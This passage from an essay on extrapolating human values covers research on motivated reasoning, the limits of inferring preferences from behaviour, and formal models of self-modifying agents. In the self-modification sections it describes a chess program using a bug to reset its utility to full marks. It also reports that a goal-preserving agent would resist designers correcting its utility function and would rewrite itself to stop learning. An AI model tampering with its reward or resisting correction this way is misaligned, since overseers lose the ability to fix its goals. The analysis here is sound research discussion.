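| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Unlike an argument about affirmative action, the task has a right answer. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so gun control went with less crime. But crime rose in 223 cities with gun control, compared with 75 where it fell and 107 cities without gun control where it rose. Anyone who compares 223 with only one of those numbers gets the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

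On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did much better. On the handgun problem, people did better when the right answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 among those with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting a first impression if it suits them and, when it doesn't, working through the numbers until they find a reason to reject it.

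They also argue that reasoning this way can make sense for the individual. One person's view on gun control has almost no effect on the law, but they could lose their friends over the wrong view. If they are right, the numerate partisans are quite good at getting something they want other than accuracy. An AI that trained Fred only to be better at reaching his goals might make him better at this kind of reasoning too.

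The finding has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics affected people's answers but did not find that it affected numerate people more. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) replicated the experiment with methods they had committed to in advance, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Some later researchers describe their result as a failure to replicate, and others as mixed.

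The original researchers replied that small or unrepresentative samples could explain such failures. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) therefore asked one of those researchers in advance what sample would be good enough. They then tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel, using the original numbers and five political topics.

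People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, but by the same amount whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half even appeared more biased. They were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half, although this difference could be chance.

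Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, found that numerate people were better at telling apart the outcomes of two invented studies. It was unclear whether numeracy changed how much they favoured their own side.

The best evidence therefore indicates that people judge evidence less critically when they like its conclusion, even if they are good with numbers. But there is little reason to think that numeracy makes this bias worse, and on average it makes people more accurate. This removes one argument against improving Fred's reasoning early.

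### Prior belief or motive

Even the 9.3-point gap may not be due to political motivation, because people whose politics favour gun control usually also believe that it works. When they misread a table that suggests it doesn't, an experimenter can't immediately tell whether they didn't want that answer or didn't expect it.

An example with invented numbers shows how honest readers could produce the same gap. Suppose Ann is 80 per cent confident, before looking, that a table will show crime falling under a ban. She knows that she reads tables like this correctly only 60 per cent of the time. At first glance, the table seems to show crime rising. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it really does is

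(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27 per cent.

Ann should conclude that she has probably misread the table, and answer that crime fell. Bob, who was 80 per cent confident that crime rose, gets the same first impression and should now be 86 per cent sure. They give different answers to the same table, though neither wants a particular answer to be right.

Data on COVID-19 suggest that expectations do matter. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. They showed no sign of favouring their own party's view. But on some topics, people of both parties were much more accurate when the table supported one conclusion than when it supported the opposite. Because both parties made the same errors, party loyalty can't explain them, but a shared expectation might.

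Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of motive and prior belief statistically. Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and prior belief had its own effect of about 6 points. Motive therefore probably plays some part, unless political identity also reflects expectations that their questions didn't measure. The researchers found no sign that numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs, which could have explained Kahan's result without any motive. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, examines how the effect is supposed to arise even if one accepts Kahan's idea of motivated reasoning.

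A better experiment would change people's motives without changing their beliefs, for example by paying them for correct answers. Whether motives or beliefs cause the errors matters for CEV because the two need different remedies. If Ann misreads tables because she has false beliefs about crime, true facts will improve her reading as well as her opinions. But if she misreads them because she would hate to agree with her opponents, she might still misread the next table even if the AI corrected every belief she has about crime.

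### Changing how people reason

Some interventions try to improve reasoning without adding any facts about the topic. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) went back to the death penalty studies and tried two instructions. Asking people to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help, and Taber and Lodge's later appeals for even-handedness also failed. Most of the bias disappeared when people were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

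The contrast is useful because both groups had the same information and a reason to be fair, while only the second had a procedure to follow. But that group followed it because an experimenter had just told them to, and most people have no one to remind them to use it.

Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether one training session could have a lasting effect. According to a summary by SamiM, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a 30-minute video reduced three biases by 19 per cent, and a 60-minute game reduced them more. The three were the habit of blaming people's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances, the belief that one is less biased than other people, and confirmation bias. Fred shows signs of all three when he thinks about Steve.

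The game gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes. It reduced bias by about 32 per cent at first and 24 per cent two months later, while the video reduced it by about 19 per cent both times. This is impressive for an hour's work, but most of the bias remained. SamiM wanted to take tests of these biases but couldn't find any, and worried that no standard tests exist. Without standard tests, it is hard to know how much a better score on the researchers' own questions reflects better thinking elsewhere.

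Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed this worry by giving the training to 290 graduate students, who also solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the training. Because of the timetable, some students had the training before the case and others had it afterwards. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the worse option, which people reach by looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

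Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on the question of order. All the students got the same training and the same case, and those who took the training before they saw the evidence made better use of it. The groups depended on the students' timetable and weren't strictly random, so they may have differed in other ways. The training was also about bias in general, and the students presumably had no strong feelings about the case. Someone who has hated a neighbour for years might find the same lesson much harder to apply.

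Training can also improve narrower skills. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, trained people in approximate arithmetic and found that their judgements of risk became more consistent. This is better evidence about the effects of numeracy than a comparison of people who already differ in it, because the researchers changed numeracy themselves. But consistency is only part of good judgement, because a person can be consistently wrong.

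*Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age* compares knowledge and training more directly. Americans aged 15 to 27 judged the accuracy of political posts, and their judgements depended heavily on whether they agreed with the posts. Those who knew more about politics were no better at spotting inaccurate posts, but those who reported lessons in how to evaluate media were. The survey can't prove that the lessons were responsible, since more careful students may remember or choose such lessons more often. Still, it fits the idea that learning more facts can't always replace learning how to judge claims.

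All of this training has a correct answer to aim at, because a post is either accurate or inaccurate, and one option in the business case is worse. The training could probably help Fred judge whether Steve hurts people. He could ask whether he would believe the same rumour about his own brother, and might realise that he wouldn't. He might also notice that he forgives his brother for things he would kill Steve for, but he wouldn't learn from the exercise which attitude to change.

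## Whether reasoning errors can be told apart from values

To correct Fred's reasoning first, an AI would have to know which parts of his mind are mistakes. When he forgives his brother for things he would kill Steve for, he may be judging the evidence badly, or he may just love his brother more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching what he does can show which is true.

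The proof models a person as two parts, a reward and a planner. The reward *R* scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns wants into actions, so it contains all the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. Applying the planner to the reward produces the person's behaviour, *p*(*R*) = π, where π covers what the person would do in every possible situation. The AI knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to observe and has to work backwards from π to *p* and *R*.

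It has no unique way to do this, just as nobody can recover two numbers from their sum. Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner will turn the one into the other, if only a planner that ignores the reward. Fred's request for box A, when the diamond is in box B, has at least four explanations:

| What Fred wants | How he chooses | Is asking for box A a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | Sensibly, but with a false belief | Yes |
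| To ask for box A | He always does what he most wants | No |
| Not to ask for box A | He always does what he least wants | Yes, like everything he does |
| Nothing | By reflex | No |

The last three rows are absurd, but a programmer can extend each one to predict everything Fred does. In the second row, the reward is 1 for whatever Fred would do in a given situation and 0 for anything else. The third row reverses both the reward and the planner, and the fourth has a reward of zero everywhere.

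*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, compares this tie to one between two theories of gravity that always make the same predictions, so a physicist can use either. But an AI that intends to act on Fred's wants needs to know which row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann add, citing an earlier theorem, that an AI that can't rule out any reward has no safe policy. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

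### Why the simplest explanation does not win

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain nearly all the information in Fred's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces that behaviour. The three absurd pairs contain almost nothing else. Suppose the shortest program for Fred's behaviour takes a million bits. A programmer could turn it into the pair in the second row of the table by adding one line that gives a point to whatever the program outputs and another that picks the action with the most points. If those lines take 200 bits, the absurd pair is within a few hundred bits of the shortest possible pair.

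The sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify how large each of Fred's biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that separated bias from value would have to include the answer. It would also have to specify which judgments about rationality are correct, since these differ between cultures and can change when the same person hears the questions in a different order. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

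The trouble with opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any pair into its opposite. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, a description of Fred as wanting the exact opposite and always failing to get it would be almost as simple. The argument does assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair had a two-character name. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

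It is also unclear why simplicity should guide the AI's choice, even where it favours one side. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no evident connection between Occam's razor and making good decisions, which is the AI's task.

### Eight articles out of ten

A programmer could exclude the absurd pairs by hand, but it is harder to choose between two sensible ones. Suppose Fred chooses ten times between an article that flatters his people and one that criticises them, and picks the flattering one eight times. His choices are slightly more one-sided than those of Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students. He may want the truth and overestimate how informative the flattering articles are, or he may want to feel that he belongs and correctly judge that these articles give him that feeling.

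A standard model of noisy choice shows how completely the two can coincide. In this model, the logarithm of the odds of picking one option over another equals the difference in how valuable they seem. Fred's odds are four to one, so the flattering articles seem better to him by ln 4, or about 1.39. Let *v* be how much better they really are by his own values, and *b* how much his bias adds. Then

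*v* + *b* = 1.39,

and his choices reveal only the sum. Correcting him has a different effect depending on how it divides:

| Reading | *v* | *b* | Flattering articles after the AI removes the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased seeker of truth | 0 | 1.39 | 5 in 10 |
| Some of each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.7 in 10 |
| Unbiased seeker of belonging | 1.39 | 0 | 8 in 10 |

The Fred who seeks belonging has no bias to remove, but on this reading he twice chose the wrong article by mistake. An AI could make him more rational by making his choices more reliable. If it doubled the effect of each difference in value, his odds of picking the flattering article would rise to sixteen to one, or 9.4 times in ten. Following the instruction "make him more rational" would therefore give the other Fred a balanced mix of articles but make this Fred's mix even less balanced.

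If the AI mistakes the Fred who seeks belonging for a biased seeker of truth, it will remove part of his loyalty to his people and treat this as a correction to his reasoning. It will actually have changed his values, which is self-modification in the narrow sense. If it instead mistakes the Fred who wants the truth for one who seeks belonging, it will make him very efficient at avoiding the truth.

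Observing more behaviour may not help distinguish reasoning errors from values. Suppose Fred reads five articles of each kind once someone offers him a shell for every correct answer about his people's history. He may have always wanted the truth and guard against his bias when more is at stake, or he may want to belong and also like shells. Kahan and colleagues give the second kind of interpretation when they argue that partisans misread data to protect their friendships, but someone who thought the partisans were simply careless could fit a planner to the same answers.

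### What Yudkowsky's procedure takes for granted

Yudkowsky's procedure of replacing a person's beliefs with the AI's own comes from a comment he wrote in 2013. In his example, an accurate model of a man predicts that he will drink a glass of bleach. When the AI's beliefs replace the man's in the model, it predicts that he would know what is in the glass and ask for water.

In a second comment, Yudkowsky considered Sobel's worry that a self who had known near perfection might think the ordinary person better off dead. He suspected the worry came from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's current situation, and weighing losses about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains. An improved self that judged this way would see ordinary life as a terrible loss. But experimenters can exploit the same habit to lead people into circular preferences, so the AI would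 have to replace it with consistent judgements of outcomes anyway. Yudkowsky would make this correction before asking for the improved self's advice. He would also give that self an accurate model of the original person, so it could see which changes the person would experience as joyful.

In this procedure, then, part of the rationality improvement comes before the consultation. Three assumptions make that possible.

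One assumption is that a mind contains values and beliefs as separate parts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that a reward function can represent what people value, because some values are incommensurable and people construct many preferences as they go along. If Fred works out how much he cares about Steve only when somebody asks, the AI has no finished value to extract.

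Another assumption is that the AI already has the right planner and reward. The bleach example seems easy because nearly everyone agrees that the man wants water, but his behaviour alone is equally consistent with his wanting bleach.

The third is that the AI knows how to repair an inconsistency. Suppose Fred has ten shells, and someone offers him a coin toss in which he either loses them all or gains fifteen more. If he counts losses double, the toss is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 20 = −2.5 to him, so he refuses. Now suppose he has no shells, and can choose between ten for certain and a coin toss for nothing or twenty-five. He sees only gains, so he values the toss at 12.5 and takes it. Both choices are between keeping ten shells and an even chance of ending up with none or twenty-five, so his answers conflict. The AI could make him value every shell equally, and then he would accept both tosses.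 Or it could make him value each shell after the tenth only half as much. Twenty-five shells would then be worth 17.5 to him and the toss 8.75, so he would refuse both times. Either repair makes him consistent, and the choice between them depends on whether his caution was an error or something he values.

Yudkowsky makes a similar judgement about addiction. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a great idea, but he doesn't want that craving to count in his volition as a reason to give him heroin. Most people would agree, but this judgement depends on a view about which desires deserve weight, and the AI would need a source for that view.

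### Looking inside, asking, and relying on shared judgement

The theorem applies to behaviour, so one reply is to look at the brain that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice, who has a strong hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob, expect to lose, and hope to flatter him. Someone who could read the procedure she follows could tell which motive she has, even though she calls either way. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his confident manner and calls if it is below a half. An AI could similarly check whether Fred picks articles by predicting what he will learn or how his friends will react.

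This seems to answer a reader called Veedrac, who objected that the proof concerns abstract pairs and doesn't show that simplicity fails for physical people. Someone competently pursuing a good outcome might well be physically simpler than someone incompetently pursuing a bad one. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that a preference is an interpretation somebody chooses to apply to an agent, not a fact about the world. The brain scan has the same difficulty, because someone has to say what the parts of the procedure mean. Neurons don't have names like "chance of winning", as a variable in Alice's program does.

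In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up post, the post's author makes a more definite proposal to build a person's preferences from how they mark outcomes as better or worse when they imagine situations. A commenter pointed out that when Fred imagines Steve, Fred's brain contains a small model of Steve with its own marks, which the AI would need some rule for ignoring. The commenter also doubted that neuroscience could supply the data within ten years, but was more optimistic about this approach than about any other.

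Another reply is to take people at their word when they express regret. *Normative assumptions* tests this on a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If stated regret is accurate, the person prefers the sword. But this doesn't show that they are rational, because they might want the sword, also want to lie about it, and be bad at lying. Watching them over many trials helps, because if they consistently try to get what they say they want, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are rational. Simplicity does help here, but much less once the AI has to allow for context, such as a present from a beloved but formal relative. Fred is a difficult case for this method. He might sincerely say that he reads to learn the truth because saying so is part of belonging, much as he says he wants to kill Steve for hurting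 people.

The most practical reply is that people judge one another's motives all the time and mostly agree. Almost everyone thinks, for example, that drunkenness impairs judgement and that paying more for chocolate because of one's social security number doesn't express a deep value. *Is my result wrong* accepts this and explains it by supposing that humans have a similar capacity for empathy. The assumptions built into that capacity let a person infer what someone else wants from what they do. The post maintains that the theorem still holds, because those assumptions don't come from the behaviour.

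The post also warns that this shared judgement works only in typical situations and would start to fail for people who modify themselves arbitrarily. This is a reason for CEV to identify Fred's errors early. His neighbours can tell that he is being unfair to Steve, but they may have no reliable opinion about a Fred with twice as many neurons and fifty more years of growth.

### Recent work on learning from imperfect people

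Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly made progress by fixing one unknown to infer another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants, what they believe and how much they discount the future. An observer who can assume that a player serving in a game wants to win it can work out what the player believes about each serve. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with 1,000 simulated drivers in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They gave their program the drivers' values, in which reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10 and hitting a parked car lost 100, and had it infer what each driver tended to overlook. It recovered a tendency to ignore cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the large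 penalty for hitting a car largely overrode the tendency to ignore them. So even with the drivers' values given, the biases that could do most harm were harder to detect.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning, such as a viewer finding out which films they like, instead of assuming that the person already acts well. If an observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero over time, it can discover their best action in each situation but nothing general about the rest of their preferences. For example, someone who always picks thrillers may love them, or may like every film equally. The observer learns much more if it assumes that the person chooses noisily in proportion to value, with a known amount of noise, and that their estimates of value eventually become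 accurate. The observer can then infer how much the person values each option from how often they make worse choices.

That is the model from the article example with *b* set to zero in the long run. An observer who applied it to Fred would assume from the start that the whole 1.39 came from his values, and so would conclude that he seeks belonging. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method meant to improve on this when AI models learn from people's ratings. The method varies how rational a person is assumed to be from one response to the next, but it still needs some way of recognising a biased response.

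*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models confirmation bias in a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and who mistakes some failures for successes. Suppose a source is right half the time and Fred misses 60 per cent of its errors. The source then seems to him to be right 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 80 per cent of the time. His choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased reader whose source really is right 80 per cent of the time. In simulations, no method of identifying the biased users from their actions did better than chance.

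If the user's bias grows with confidence, the observer can do better by intervening to make the favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could tell the two kinds of user apart quite reliably after 16 rounds if it could force them to keep choosing the option, and after 27 if it couldn't. Biechy and colleagues think even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. An AI would face fewer practical obstacles with a model of Fred, although it might have obligations to the model.

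Even this test assumes that the user wants the option to succeed. If flattering articles kept turning out to be false, someone who wanted truth but was biased would keep reading them. So would an unbiased person who wanted belonging, because they never chose the articles for accuracy. The experiment distinguishes a bias from an unusual world, but it does not show which of these two readings of Fred is correct.

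*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) explains why a person's values can't always be inferred from records alone. If two possible people would leave identical records but want different things, any procedure that uses only those records will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. Longer records of the same kind don't help, but reliable statements from the person, interventions, or a justified restriction on who the person might be can.

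An AI could also avoid choosing between the readings. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes picking the option with the least bad worst case across every reward that fits the data. If Fred seeks either truth or belonging, the AI might offer him an accurate summary of the critical articles and let him ignore it, which would help a Fred who seeks truth and do little harm to one who seeks belonging. But this works only after someone has ruled out some of the readings, because no action is safe if Fred might want the opposite of everything he pursues.

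### How much the AI has to presuppose

The AI can identify some of Fred's reasoning errors without knowing his extrapolated values. The programmers can begin with a partial list of errors drawn from present human judgement, such as counting the same rumour twice or mistaking a warning for a joke. These are mistakes about the evidence whatever Fred wants, and the AI can check many of them against the world. This avoids a vicious circle in which the AI would need Fred's extrapolated values to identify his errors, but would have to correct those errors before it could find the values.

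The list is still a substantive commitment. *Normative assumptions* treats such assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants, because no observation could prove them wrong. If two teams of programmers disagreed about whether loyalty or caution belongs on the list, they would define what Fred wants differently. They would probably agree about whether he has misjudged Steve's behaviour, but might disagree a great deal about how much more he should forgive his brother.

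A wrong entry does more harm the more thoroughly the AI applies it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism, an AI that has settled on someone's reward has a reason to override any of that person's choices that are less than perfectly rational, if only to make the person better at pursuing that reward. They admit that the formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. If the AI had settled on the wrong reward, it would do more damage the more rational it made Fred. This favours keeping the first corrections small and limited to errors that nearly everyone would recognise.

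For the ten articles, the AI could first correct Fred's beliefs about how informative each kind is, then let him choose again. If he switches to five of each, he probably wanted the truth. If he still picks eight flattering ones, he may value belonging, or his bias may have survived the correction, so the AI should ask him before changing anything else.

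## What models and tests of self-modifying agents show

When the AI asks Fred what to change next, his answer depends on how he judges the person he would become. Researchers have studied this kind of judgement in mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves, and more recently in software that edits its own code. An agent in the mathematical models is far simpler than a person. It has beliefs about the world, a utility function that scores outcomes, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. This simplicity lets researchers calculate how rational an agent has to be before it can safely change itself.

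### Three ways to judge a future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that always take the action they rate highest. At each step, the agent acts in the world and picks the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Each step can earn between 0 and 1, and its value is multiplied by *γ*, a number less than 1, for every step of delay. The best possible future is therefore worth 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*).

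Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns its score by winning. Because of a bug, the program can type a command that resets its utility function to give full marks to everything. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it rates the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on following its present policy whatever changes it makes to itself.
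- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, and it correctly predicts that a changed self will act differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *γ* is 0.9 and the program now wins 60 per cent of its games. After the change it would lose every game, because it would no longer have any reason to win. Counting from the next game on, the agents would rate the two options like this:

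| Agent | Leave itself alone | Use the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. In the realistic case, if the agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of it also chooses perfectly by the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties at random.

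All three agents maximise their own objectives perfectly, so perfect maximisation is not enough to protect an agent's goals. The agent must also judge the future by its present goals and foresee what it would do after being changed. A hedonistic Fred who is troubled by his hatred of Steve would be as pleased to stop minding the hatred as to stop hating Steve. A realistic Fred would refuse the pill in Arbital's example that makes murder seem right, because he can foresee the murders he would commit and objects to them now.

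### How small errors of choice grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) considered four limitations a realistic agent might have: it may choose imperfectly, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or be too impatient. For each, they calculated the most value the agent could lose from step *t* onwards.

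| Limitation | Most it can lose, from step *t* on |
|---|---|
| Its plan falls short of the best by up to *ε* | *ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*) |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to *ε* at each step | 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*) |
| Its probabilities are wrong by up to *ε* | 2/(1 − *γ*) − 2/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*)) |
| It uses *γ* when the right factor is a larger number, *g* | About (2*g*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − *g*), where *γ*ᵏ = ½ |

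Only the loss from imperfect choice can grow with time, because only its formula contains *t*. If *γ* = 0.9, a perfect future is worth 10. An agent whose plan falls short by at most 0.1 can then lose 1 per cent of the maximum at the first step, 8 per cent by step 21, and everything from step 45 on.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. A plan to become useless at step 45 would destroy a value of 10 at that step. Discounted to the first step, the loss is only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 might adopt the plan. An agent that couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.1 of the best choice in every situation would never lose more than 0.1.

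The result seems to support putting rationality first. An agent that chooses perfectly but has somewhat wrong beliefs or values loses no more with the power to modify itself than without it, since it never makes a change that looks bad according to those beliefs and values. But the losses from wrong beliefs or values can still be large. With *γ* still at 0.9, an agent whose probabilities are wrong by 0.01 can lose 17 per cent of the maximum. An agent that uses a *γ* of 0.9 when it should use 0.99 can lose 87 per cent, because it will give up all later rewards for about seven steps of rewards now.

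No level of rationality makes the agent safe either. If its first error were a hundred times smaller, the point at which it could lose everything would move only from step 45 to step 89. Greater patience delays that point more. With *γ* = 0.99 and a first error of 1 per cent of the maximum, it comes at step 460.

Tětek and colleagues present these as worst cases, not as predictions for every such agent. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. By the same formula, if an outsider could confirm every ten steps that the agent's whole plan was still within 0.1 of the best, the agent could never lose more than about 0.26. The outsider would need to be able to judge the plan, which may be as hard as making it.

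### Why an agent cannot certify its own reasoning

An agent might try to avoid such errors by changing itself only when it has proved that the change is safe. This approach runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

1. The agent reasons in a formal system *T*, and acts only when it can prove in *T* that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will face situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check each of its actions in advance.
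3. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever *T* contains a proof that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, if *T* can prove "if *X* is provable in *T*, then *X* is true", then *T* can already prove *X*.
5. So the agent can obtain the guarantee for a particular statement only if it could have proved that statement directly. If it could obtain the guarantee for all statements, it could prove all of them, including the false ones.

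The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor can approve only one that is weaker still. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of power. Weaver also points out that an agent cannot affirm that even its present reasoning is sound. An agent that refuses to change still has this problem, because it has no proof that its unmodified self will reason correctly tomorrow.

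*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the usual logics of ideal knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself. It proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency. If ideal rationality includes having a general proof that one's own reasoning is sound, an agent of this kind can't become ideally rational either before or after it modifies itself.

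Such a proof is probably unnecessary. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that proofs about the outside world start from assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculation. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes that people trust themselves, when they do, because they have usually been right, not because an axiom tells them to. He would treat his own judgement much like a wise colleague's, as evidence that further evidence can outweigh. If he learned both that he gave some statement a probability of 49 per cent and that it was true, he would start believing it.

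Christiano concludes that an AI that shares our values and estimates as well as we do will judge possible successors about as well as we would. He adds that an old version can watch its successor work, and that there may be fewer changes to check than people fear, since ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold. This argument is persuasive for an agent that already has good judgment and good values, but the people whom CEV extrapolates may have neither.

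Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, formalizes trust without proof. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and keeps revising them. The probabilities work like prices. If a statement has a probability of 70 per cent, a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If it kept repeating a mistake that such a strategy could detect, a trader could bet against it for ever.

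Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 80 per cent, then on that supposition it gives the statement at least about 80 per cent now. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because high confidence is not proof. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory also covers only beliefs, so it could justify Fred in trusting his future opinion about whether Steve hurts people, but it doesn't show whether he should trust his future opinion about how much that matters.

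### Flaws that survive self-approval

A realistic agent protects its utility function even when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent would resist designers who tried to correct the function. If the designers intended the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it stopped learning. It might also stop exploring the world, because exploration usually lowers expected utility by its present estimates, and then it would never discover that those estimates were wrong.

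A flaw in how an agent decides can survive in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the visible prize is $1,000 and the predictor's closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A causal decision theorist rates an act only by what it causes. The money is already in place when the theorist chooses, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, and the theorist takes both.

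Suppose the player is a program that follows this theory, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. On Monday the program learns that the predictor will read its code on Tuesday to predict its choice, and offer the boxes on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday would therefore affect the prediction. The program can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if it rewrites itself to take one box, and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 if it stays as it is, so it rewrites itself.

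Suppose a second predictor read the code on Sunday. Nothing the program does on Monday can change that prediction, so a rule to take only one box from this predictor would cost it $1,000. The program therefore rewrites itself to take one box if the predictor read its code after the rewrite, and both boxes otherwise. Its expected payoff against the Sunday predictor is still about $11,000, compared with $990,000 for a program that had always been disposed to take one box. Further self-improvement would not remove the exception, because later rewrites can't change Sunday's prediction either.

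Philosophers disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake, and a causal decision theorist would say the new program is right to do so in the Sunday case. Whoever is right, two programs that start with different decision theories can each improve themselves by their own standards and end up permanently different. If one of those theories is mistaken, the program's approval of its own changes won't reveal the mistake.

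Christiano considers a version of this worry in which the first AI wrongly rejects some valid pattern of reasoning and so designs successors that reject it too. He is sceptical, because a system trying to predict accurately will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning help it do so. That is a good reply for errors that cause false predictions. Fred, for example, can learn to distrust rumours by noticing how often they are false. But the exception for Sunday's predictor doesn't cause false predictions, because the program correctly predicts that it will probably find the closed box empty. An excessive hatred needn't cause them either.

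### Tests instead of proofs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had a workable version until language models could write programs. The systems that followed tested their rewrites instead of proving that they would help.

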